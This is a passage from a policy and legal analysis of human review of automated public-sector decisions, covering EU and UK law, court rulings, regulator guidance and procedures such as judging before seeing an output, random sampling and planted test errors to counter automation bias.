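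A benefit officer can often draw this distinction more easily than the judges could. A signed statement from the aunt is relevant to whether the $1,200 deposit was a loan, and the program that flagged the deposit never had that statement. The officer's impression that the nephew is honest is also new information, but it is much less likely to improve the decision.

An agency cannot identify its better reviewers from override rates, because the better group of judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other group. Years of experience did not distinguish the groups either. Police work was the only background characteristic that did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A cap on overrides would have restrained both groups alike. If the court had instead asked judges which fact justified each override, it could have checked whether those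 facts had any predictive value. It could then have told a judge who repeatedly wrote "no telephone number" that this fact had none.

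## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Officials seem to improve on a system's output mainly when they have relevant information that the system lacks. Laws in the EU and the UK often require an agency to have a person review the output. These laws differ on whether the reviewer must look for such information, and almost none address how much time the reviewer gets.

### The European ban on solely automated decisions

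The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Regulators treat this as a ban. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

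Article 22 does not define a proper review, but European data protection authorities did so in guidelines they finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) notes in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that the guidelines also rule out "fabricating human involvement" to escape Article 22. If an agency's review is a sham, its decision counts as solely automated and is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

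The exception for decisions authorised by law is the most useful to public bodies, but it gives citizens the least certain protection. The other two exceptions let a person demand that a human look at the decision afterwards, whereas this one requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards, which may or may not include a human reviewer.

Dutch law lets public bodies make automated decisions that do not rely on profiling (using personal data to assess or predict something about a person) and leaves each body to choose the safeguards. The data protection regulator told the finance ministry that this provision was not valid legislation by itself (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024)). An automated decision is lawful only if another statute supplies the safeguards, although general administrative law can often do so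 if the body applies it well.

The ban also covers only decisions with serious effects. In the same advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that a light, routine tax check does not normally affect someone significantly, even if it takes up their time and makes their mistakes more likely to be found. Software may therefore flag a tax return for such a check without anyone reviewing the choice first, provided an official then decides whether the taxpayer faces any consequences. If the tax office automatically stores the flag or shares it for other purposes, the effect can quickly become significant, and the office then needs a specific law that permits this.

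Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise draft among national governments appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and a summary by the Society for Computers & Law lists no change to the article (*EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Negotiations start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

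### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far an agency can avoid Article 22 by placing an official at the end of the process. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

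The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to a paper of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, this holds even when a person takes the final decision. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

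The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads the judgment as covering a score that the bank almost always follows. On that reading, the judgment could well cover the Polish profiles, since counsellors accepted nearly all of them. Nobody knows, however, how many of the same profiles the counsellors would have chosen without the program.

SCHUFA therefore gives an agency reason to worry about a very low override rate, but it does not specify how an official should review a case. An earlier judgment gave more guidance on this.

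### Passengers who match a profile

In June 2022 the same court ruled on the records that airlines send to special units in each EU country (C-817/19). Software compares the records with databases and with criteria for terrorism and serious crime. Many of the matches are false, and an EU directive requires staff to review every match by non-automated means before passing it on.

The Court ruled that governments must give the staff who carry out that review clear and precise rules. Each unit needs objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in a serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The unit must also document its work. If the reviewer and the software reach different results, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's.

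Under the last requirement, a match has no further effect unless a person confirms it. This reverses the usual position of an official who has doubts, such as a Polish counsellor, who had to justify departing from the program. The Court also barred systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because nobody might be able to work out why such a system had produced a match, which would leave the passenger unable to challenge it effectively.

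The judgment concerns police work under one directive, so a benefits agency does not have to follow it. It also sets no limit on how many matches one staff member may review in a day.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 14 mainly applies to the developer, who must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

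An agency could argue that it has met these duties by providing a day's training and a button marked "override", even if the official has 60 outputs to get through. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act does not define it that way. Legislators were able to prescribe staffing, and did so for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

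The high-risk rules that impose these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in May 2026 the Parliament and the governments agreed to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). For uses such as benefit decisions, the rules now apply from December 2027.

Even then they will leave out a lot of government software. The Act is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably exclude the Dutch child benefit system and something like Robodebt's averaging. A person can lose just as much money through a badly written rule as through a badly trained model, and an official reviewing the result needs the same things in both cases.

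### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

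The new law changes what an agency risks by running a poor review. A decision without real review was unlawful under the old law unless an exception applied, but is now often lawful, provided that the agency informs the person and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they will affect many decisions about disability benefits.

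The statute does not say what makes involvement meaningful, except that one must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The UK regulator filled in the rest in draft guidance of March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). According to the draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
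- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The official should do all this for every decision about a person. If an agency checks only a sample of outputs, the other decisions remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement, so a Polish counsellor would not count as a reviewer merely because she filled in the questionnaire. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the final version was due in the summer.

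The last item on the list covers only the factors "on which the decision was based", whereas the European guidelines refer to all the relevant data. In the example of the aunt's loan, the program based its flag on a bank deposit and a declaration of income. An officer could consider both carefully without finding out about the loan. The ICO's list is not exhaustive, so she can look further, but it doesn't clearly require her to.

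The British and Dutch data protection regulators use almost the same example of human review. In the ICO's version, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager issues a warning after reviewing the system's data. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. In the version from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in later than her colleagues, and the reviewer notices that she had a dentist's appointment that day. Unlike the British manager, who checked the system's record, the Dutch reviewer found relevant information that the record left out.

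The ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently (ICO (2026)). This is not surprising, given how much the two credible definitions differ.

### Older duties on public bodies

Administrative law required officials to think about individual cases long before anyone regulated algorithms. Under the English rule against *fettering discretion*, an authority that has a choice may not apply a policy so rigidly that it stops considering exceptions.

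The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), concerned a threshold that a modern program could apply automatically. The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that a large department needs such rules, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because officials had considered its arguments before refusing.

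An agency that uses software to apply its policy must therefore leave someone free to depart from that policy. But this rule applies only where the law already gives discretion. If the legislation fixed the criteria and left Australia's aged-care delegates nothing to decide, as the department argues, they could not rely on the rule to change a funding level.

The *duty to investigate* comes closer to covering the official's need for outside information. Since the *Tameside* case of 1976, decision-makers in England have had to take reasonable steps to find the facts they need to answer the right question. Courts let the authority decide how much inquiry is reasonable and rarely intervene unless its choice was irrational.

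German law is stricter. Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to investigate the facts on its own initiative, including those that favour the citizen. Since 2017, an authority that uses automated equipment to issue a decision must also take account of facts the citizen has reported that are relevant to her case and that the automated procedure would not pick up.

This addresses the problem of facts that have no place on the screen. A South African applicant who could not upload a funeral receipt would have had a strong argument under the German rule, because the agency would have had to consider her explanation of the deposit. But the rule about automation depends on the citizen speaking up. A man who doesn't know that a program has treated a loan from his aunt as income has no reason to mention it.

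### The most detailed definition

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published a draft on what makes human intervention meaningful. Most of the other rules describe the reviewer's powers, but the draft also covers day-to-day working conditions.

The regulator wants reviewers to look beyond the algorithm's data where necessary and contact the person about an unusual or missing entry. An empty address field might mean that someone's address is protected, and a suspiciously large sum might result from a misplaced comma. If reviewers are not free to make such judgments, the decision may still count as solely automated. However, the regulator does not want them to ask for everything, because a request for more data can itself be a burden.

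To be competent, reviewers should be able to make the decision without the algorithm and know roughly how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. If one person can't do both, a team can divide the work. The draft cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

It sets no minimum review time, since the right amount depends on the decision. It includes questions for the agency to answer, such as how long a reviewer usually spends on an output, how many she handles a day and whether she has to review a minimum number. It warns that targets can stop reviewers from taking the time they need.

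Under the draft, reviewers should be free to go against the algorithm and should not be punished for making a mistake. It cites Poland, where a trainer who had helped to design the profiling tool told counsellors not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. But the draft also states that reviewers may face consequences for incorrect decisions, and it doesn't explain how a consequence differs from a punishment.

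Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises the responses of public bodies, companies and academics to the consultation. Some argued that review cannot be meaningful if nobody can explain the algorithm's results in terms people understand. Others thought the reviewer should be involved earlier, rather than receive a finished decision from the algorithm. Several asked what legal status the document would have.

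The final version of the guidance appeared in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, it requires that reviewers have manageable workloads and real authority to override the system. The regulator's announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it as practical help. The announcement also says that the guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly, although respondents had asked about both. An agency that gives its staff three minutes per output may therefore be failing to follow the guidance, but a court would still have to decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

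### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Outside information | Time | Power to overrule | Protection from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and guidelines | Yes, "all the relevant data" | No | Yes | No |
| SCHUFA judgment | No | No | Only indirectly | No |
| Passenger-record judgment | Partly, through criteria for checking a match | No | Yes, and the person's result prevails | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Only if "support" includes it | Yes | No |
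| UK test with ICO draft | Not clearly | No, only review before the decision takes effect | Yes | No |
| Administrative law | Yes, most strongly in Germany | No | Only where the law gives a choice | No |
| Dutch regulator's guidance | Yes | Yes, but no minimum | Yes | Yes, in the 2025 draft |

Nearly every rule gives the reviewer power to overrule, which an agency can provide cheaply by adding a sentence to a manual and a button to a screen. Giving reviewers enough time means paying more in salaries. The time needed also varies between decisions, so a fixed statutory figure, such as 90 minutes, would be wrong for most cases. But a law could require an agency to calculate how many full assessments its staff can complete and compare that figure with the number of outputs they receive.

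Protecting reviewers from penalty is easier to write into law, and the EU has already done it for one group. Under its 2024 directive on platform work, companies that manage drivers and couriers by algorithm must have enough staff to oversee the automated decisions. Those staff must have the authority to override the decisions and be protected from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. The directive does not cover officials who review benefit claims, so they may have less legal protection than someone who reviews a courier's suspended account.

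One argument against copying that rule is that public employees often have strong job security already, and a total ban on consequences would also protect an official who overrules outputs out of prejudice. A narrower rule could protect overrides that the official has explained in good faith, but it would do little about milder discouragements, such as an irritated supervisor or an extra form.

A law that requires a human reviewer but gives her neither time nor protection may mainly change who gets blamed. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that errors often result from wider choices about a system, and that having a reviewer makes the system look legitimate.

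### What a judge can see in one file

Suppose a woman loses her benefit after an official confirms a fraud flag, and she argues in court that nobody really reviewed her case. The agency produces a file containing the flag, the official's user ID, the date and perhaps a sentence stating that the official considered all the relevant information. The file could be exactly the same whether the official spent a morning on the case or confirmed the flag after ten seconds.

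The judge can learn almost nothing from the outcome either. Suppose a careful official overrules one output in ten and a careless one overrules none, and the judge initially thinks each type equally likely. One file in which the official agreed with the system lowers the probability that she was careful from 50% to about 47%. If the judge could read fifty of her files and she had agreed in all of them, the probability would fall to about 0.5%.

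| Share of outputs a careful official overrules | Probability that she was careful after 1 agreement | After 50 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 38% |

If the system is accurate, as in the second row, a judge can conclude little from even fifty files, because a careful official would seldom find anything to overrule. The judge would also need to know the system's error rate, which many agencies have never measured.

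Better evidence usually exists. Computer logs may show how long the official had the file open, whether she looked at any other record and how many cases she closed that day. But claimants normally see only their own files, and they can't ask for the logs unless they know the logs exist.

Agencies also tend to keep the fullest records of the cases least likely to end in a lawsuit. In the Home Office's IPIC tool, a caseworker must explain why she rejected a recommendation but not why she accepted one. The people most likely to sue are those harmed by an accepted recommendation, and their files contain no reasoning. The ICO's draft would have agencies record how a person was involved in each decision. That would help if the record listed what the reviewer checked, but an agency could read the draft loosely and require only a tick next to "reviewed".

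Courts can sometimes tell when a human review is only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that Uber's human checks on drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud were little more than symbolic. The GDPR helped the drivers because it requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so Uber could not win merely by asserting that its staff had been involved. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applies the same idea to public bodies. It considers that a public body must be able to explain how an automated selection affected its decision, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court.

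Many bodies would struggle to do so. In 2025 the regulator asked the Dutch tax administration about its more than 100 automated selection tools. For over half, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). For some tools there was no human intervention, or the tax administration did not know whether there was any. The regulator noted that a selection without serious effects doesn't always need human intervention. Still, an internal note, Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), records the regulator's conclusion that the available information did not show whether the tax administration met Article 22. A judge with one taxpayer's file has much less information than the regulator, which could question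 the whole organisation.

Claimants may therefore do better with the older duties, which don't require them to prove how the official reviewed the case. If a rule like Germany's had applied to the man on SSI and he had sent in his aunt's signed statement, he could show the judge that the statement was in the file and that the decision did not take it into account. It would not matter whether the officer had skipped it in a hurry or trusted the program too much.

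His case is weaker if the officer never wrote to the aunt. The file then contains no statement that the officer could have ignored, so he has to argue that the officer should have sought one. A German court could hold the authority to its duty to investigate. An English court would ask only whether it was reasonable for the officer to stop where she did, and the agency could answer that several hundred flags were waiting.

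## Procedures that make review easier

An agency can change a good deal without a court ruling or a new law, because it decides what officials must enter on the screen, how many outputs each official receives and what happens to someone who makes a mistake. Researchers have tested few of the proposed changes in public offices, and most of the evidence comes from experiments with volunteers, students and doctors. Every change also takes time or money.

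### Explaining agreement as well as disagreement

An agency could ask officials to give a reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one, whereas IPIC requires a reason only for rejections. If this removes the extra effort of overruling, the official's threshold in the threshold model falls from 82% to 73%, with the same invented penalties as before. People harmed by an accepted output would also have some reasoning in their files to challenge.

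Writing reasons for 60 outputs at two minutes each would take two hours of a seven-hour day, leaving the official in the earlier illustration time to fully assess one case instead of two. She might also start pasting the same sentence into every file. It would be quicker for her to tick which records she opened besides the output. At 20 seconds a case, this would take 20 minutes a day and still leave time for two full assessments. But if rejections still need a paragraph, rejecting an output would still take longer than accepting one, though the difference would be smaller.

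No experiment seems to have tested whether having officials explain why they agree with a system makes them check its output more carefully or only gives them more to write. Official advice has concentrated on disagreement. The EDPS, for example, suggests that officials may need to explain why they reject an output. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) listed written justifications for overrides among the practices that agencies already used and researchers still had to evaluate.

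### Deciding before the output appears

To reduce automation bias, an agency can have the official record her own view before she sees the software's output and makes a final decision. The records would also show how often she changed her mind to match the software, which cannot be worked out from the override rate. The EDPS suggests this order for decisions that are not urgent.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this procedure on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final choice. A second group saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and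 the misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

When the recommendation was misleading, judging the case before seeing it nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer (an odds ratio of 1.91). It also cut the odds of fully copying the recommendation by 60%. For example, if 40% of the people who saw a misleading recommendation first had answered correctly, an odds ratio of 1.91 would mean that about 56% of those who judged first did so.

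When the recommendation was right, those who judged first gave slightly worse answers than the other group (an odds ratio of 0.82), but the difference was not statistically significant. People may stick to a first answer even after seeing a better one. Even a small loss of accuracy in these cases could matter a lot in a public office, because most outputs there are presumably right.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that officials who see the output first decide correctly in 40% of those cases and 80% of the rest. Using Yan's two odds ratios, having officials judge each case before seeing the output would produce about 16 more correct decisions where the output was wrong and 30 fewer where it was right. Here, judging first would help only if more than about 17% of outputs were wrong. But the true reduction in correct decisions where the output is right could be zero, and then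 judging first would help at any error rate.

Two earlier experiments on legal verdicts, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), had similar results. Participants who judged before seeing incorrect AI support were more accurate than those who saw it first. When the support was correct, those who saw it first did better in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample.

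Participants in these experiments had the evidence. An official who judges a case before seeing the software's result, but from a file that repeats the software's data, will probably make the same mistake as the software. A fraud flag is also hard to hide from her, since she may have the file only because the software flagged it. The agency could mix in unflagged files so that she could not tell which were flagged, but she would need time to review those too.

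### Prompts that interrupt a quick decision

Judging first is an example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that stops people from accepting an output automatically. Other such designs make people wait for an explanation or ask them a question.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 participants. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that forcing designs also made people rely less on correct predictions.

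The designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They did especially badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This is worrying for public agencies, because judging the risk a person poses is closer to an official's work than most laboratory tasks are.

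The content of a prompt seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on people writing with AI. A prompt about the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding to mental effort, and worked better than "what if" questions or a combination of the two. But participants described the "what if" prompt as more helpful for giving feedback to the AI, so an agency that chose a prompt based on staff preference might choose the less effective one.

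For the $1,200 deposit in the earlier example, the prompt could be "What does this flag assume about the money?" An officer who answers "that it is income" knows what to ask the man. General advice to be critical may help much less. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants and no algorithm. Brief instructions to focus on the evidence or to try to disprove one's own belief did not make participants' judgments of an innocent suspect more accurate.

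### Putting the time in the timetable

Prompts are of little use if officials have no time to follow them up. The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time for the decision at hand. For instance, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The EDPS does not specify a minimum or provide measurements of how much decisions improve with extra time.

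An agency can limit the number of outputs each official receives. The table uses the earlier figures of 420 minutes a day, three minutes for a glance and 90 for a full assessment.

| Share of outputs assessed in full | Minutes needed for 60 outputs | Officials needed for 60 outputs | Most outputs one official can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 441 | 1.05 | 57 |
| 10% | 702 | 1.67 | 35 |
| 20% | 1,224 | 2.91 | 20 |
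| 100% | 5,400 | 12.86 | 4 |

If the agency wants one output in ten assessed in full, it has to cap the caseload at 35, and the other 25 people will have to wait unless it hires staff to take their cases.

An agency could reserve time for review without adding staff. For an official with 60 outputs, it could set aside three hours a day for full assessments and not count closed cases during that time. This would not help an official with 140 outputs, who has no time left to reserve.

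### Assessing a random sample in full

An agency can estimate its system's error rate by having officials fully assess a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. The sample would include cases in which officials had accepted the output, so those who wrongly followed the system could also be found out. Comparing the new assessments with the original decisions would show how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly overrule.

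If an official with 60 cases fully assesses a 5% sample, she spends 270 minutes on those three cases and another 171 minutes glancing at the other 57. That adds up to 441 minutes, but she has only 420, so the sample requires about one more official for every 20.

That estimate is too low because the random sample leaves her no time for outputs she doubts. Without the sample, she could fully assess two doubtful cases a day. Assessing those two as well as the three random ones would take her 615 minutes a day, so a team of 20 would have to grow by nine or ten people.

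A smaller sample may be enough in a large agency. At 1% of cases, each official does an extra assessment every day or two and has barely enough time left for her two doubtful cases. Twenty officials would together assess 12 random cases a day, or 240 in 20 working days. If 24 of the 240 outputs were wrong, the agency could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take about four percentage points.

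The 1% sample measures errors but misses about 99% of the people with a wrong decision. The EDPS warns that reviewers normally look at sampled decisions after these have taken effect, and that errors affecting particular groups can go unnoticed. If a minority makes up 5% of cases, a sample of 240 would include only about 12 of its members. The EDPS recommends using samples that represent different groups and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The agency must then weight the results, because the additional high-risk cases would otherwise make the system look worse than it is.

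### Errors planted on purpose

Staff who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and telling screeners immediately whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests that similar technologies could keep reviewers of automated decisions alert.

An agency might discover a drop in accuracy like the one in the mammogram experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, while 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital could not have measured this drop by only counting how often its radiologists disagreed with the system.

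A planted error in a benefits office must not affect a real person, so the agency would have to invent a claimant. That claimant would have no employer or relatives to contact, so the test can show whether an official becomes suspicious and decides to make inquiries, but not how well she would have carried them out.

The choice of planted errors also matters. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants examined an AI's data analysis containing eight planted defects. Five were visible in the text, but participants could find the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. If an agency planted only visible errors such as impossible birth dates, its staff could find them all and still miss every loan wrongly recorded as income.

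Managers would do better to use the results for training than for discipline, since staff who fear a test may learn to query everything that looks odd. The EDPS wants training to include examples of the system's failures and practice in responding to them. It cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. Simple warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified simulated tissue samples with help from an AI that was wrong about one type, then continued without it. Those warned about possible errors were less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Green is more pessimistic and cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

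### Protection in writing

The EDPS says that officials can use their power to overrule only if they do not fear open or unspoken consequences. It also wants the organisation to investigate the design of the system and the procedures when a decision goes wrong, as well as the official who reviewed it.

An agency could adopt a written rule that an official who overrules the system in good faith, and records the fact that persuaded her, faces no penalty if she later turns out to be wrong. In the threshold model, this lowers her threshold for overruling from 82% to 60%.

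If the agency also removed the extra effort of overruling, the threshold for overruling would fall to 40%. The official would then overrule some outputs she thought were probably right, because only following the system could get her into trouble. The rule should therefore also cover officials who agree with the system in good faith, which would bring the threshold back to 50%.

Asking an official for a specific fact that a colleague can check makes it harder to use the rule to disguise a prejudice. The agency could also have two officials decide independently, so that neither is solely responsible, but this doubles the time and probably makes sense only for serious decisions such as stopping a benefit.

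Nobody seems to have measured whether written protection changes what officials do, and it may not be enough. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Similarly, a benefit officer who is protected from punishment may still think her job is to save the agency money.

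### Proof before adoption

Green thinks improvements like these cannot solve the main problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of them requires an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before using it.

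In his reading, most research finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and explanations often fail to help. The promise of human review then gives governments a "false sense of security" about systems they would otherwise hesitate to adopt. He argues that if officials often have to overrule a system because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve the system or stop using it.

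He also objects to who gets the blame. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies that supplied the technology had far more say than the detective over whether the police used it.

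Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify a system, starting with a report showing that the algorithm is accurate and fair, that it suits the decision, and that officials can review it effectively. The proposal would forbid some uses no matter how accurate the system was. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. The agency would test the proposed review in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do it, and would keep monitoring it after adoption.

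In the second stage, the public or an elected body would examine the report and could refuse permission. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Under such a system, the Polish labour ministry would have had to show in advance that counsellors could recognise a wrong profile. It would probably have failed, because the law did not define who belonged in which profile. Australia's aged-care department would have found it harder to rely on trials of an earlier version of its tool.

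The proposal has drawbacks. The agency writes the report, so it has an incentive to test the review with a few keen officials who have plenty of time. Laboratory results may not hold in a busy office, which is why the continued monitoring Green proposes matters. Approval also takes time, and people lose out if it delays a good system. A strict ban on unproven systems would also prevent field trials like *Better Together?*, so the rules would need an exception for small experiments.

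### What an individual official can still add

Green does not want systems to run without people, and he accepts that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors. He and his critics disagree about how much a government can rely on such workers. His critics can reply that approving a system in advance settles only whether it works well enough in general. If an approved system is right 98% of the time and decides 100,000 cases, 2,000 people still get a wrong decision. Some of them will have circumstances that no designer thought of, which an official can discover by asking questions before their payments stop.

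Citizens also need an official who has to answer their questions. A woman who has lost her benefit can ask this official why, and the official must give a reason and can correct the decision if it is unjustified. She could not learn the reason from a report that the agency published three years earlier.

For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists and then surveyed 223 people about how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. Respondents judged a human working with a system to be more capable and better intentioned than a system that decided alone. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to consider the process fairer.

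Green could use the same result against his critics. The respondents read descriptions of the two arrangements and could not know whether the human would catch mistakes. If people trust a process more because it includes a human, they will do so even when the human reviews decisions carelessly.

An agency that cites human review as a safeguard for its system could test that safeguard before launch. It could mix invented files with unusual circumstances, such as a loan from an aunt or money for a funeral, into a normal day's work and count how many of the invented files reviewers question.
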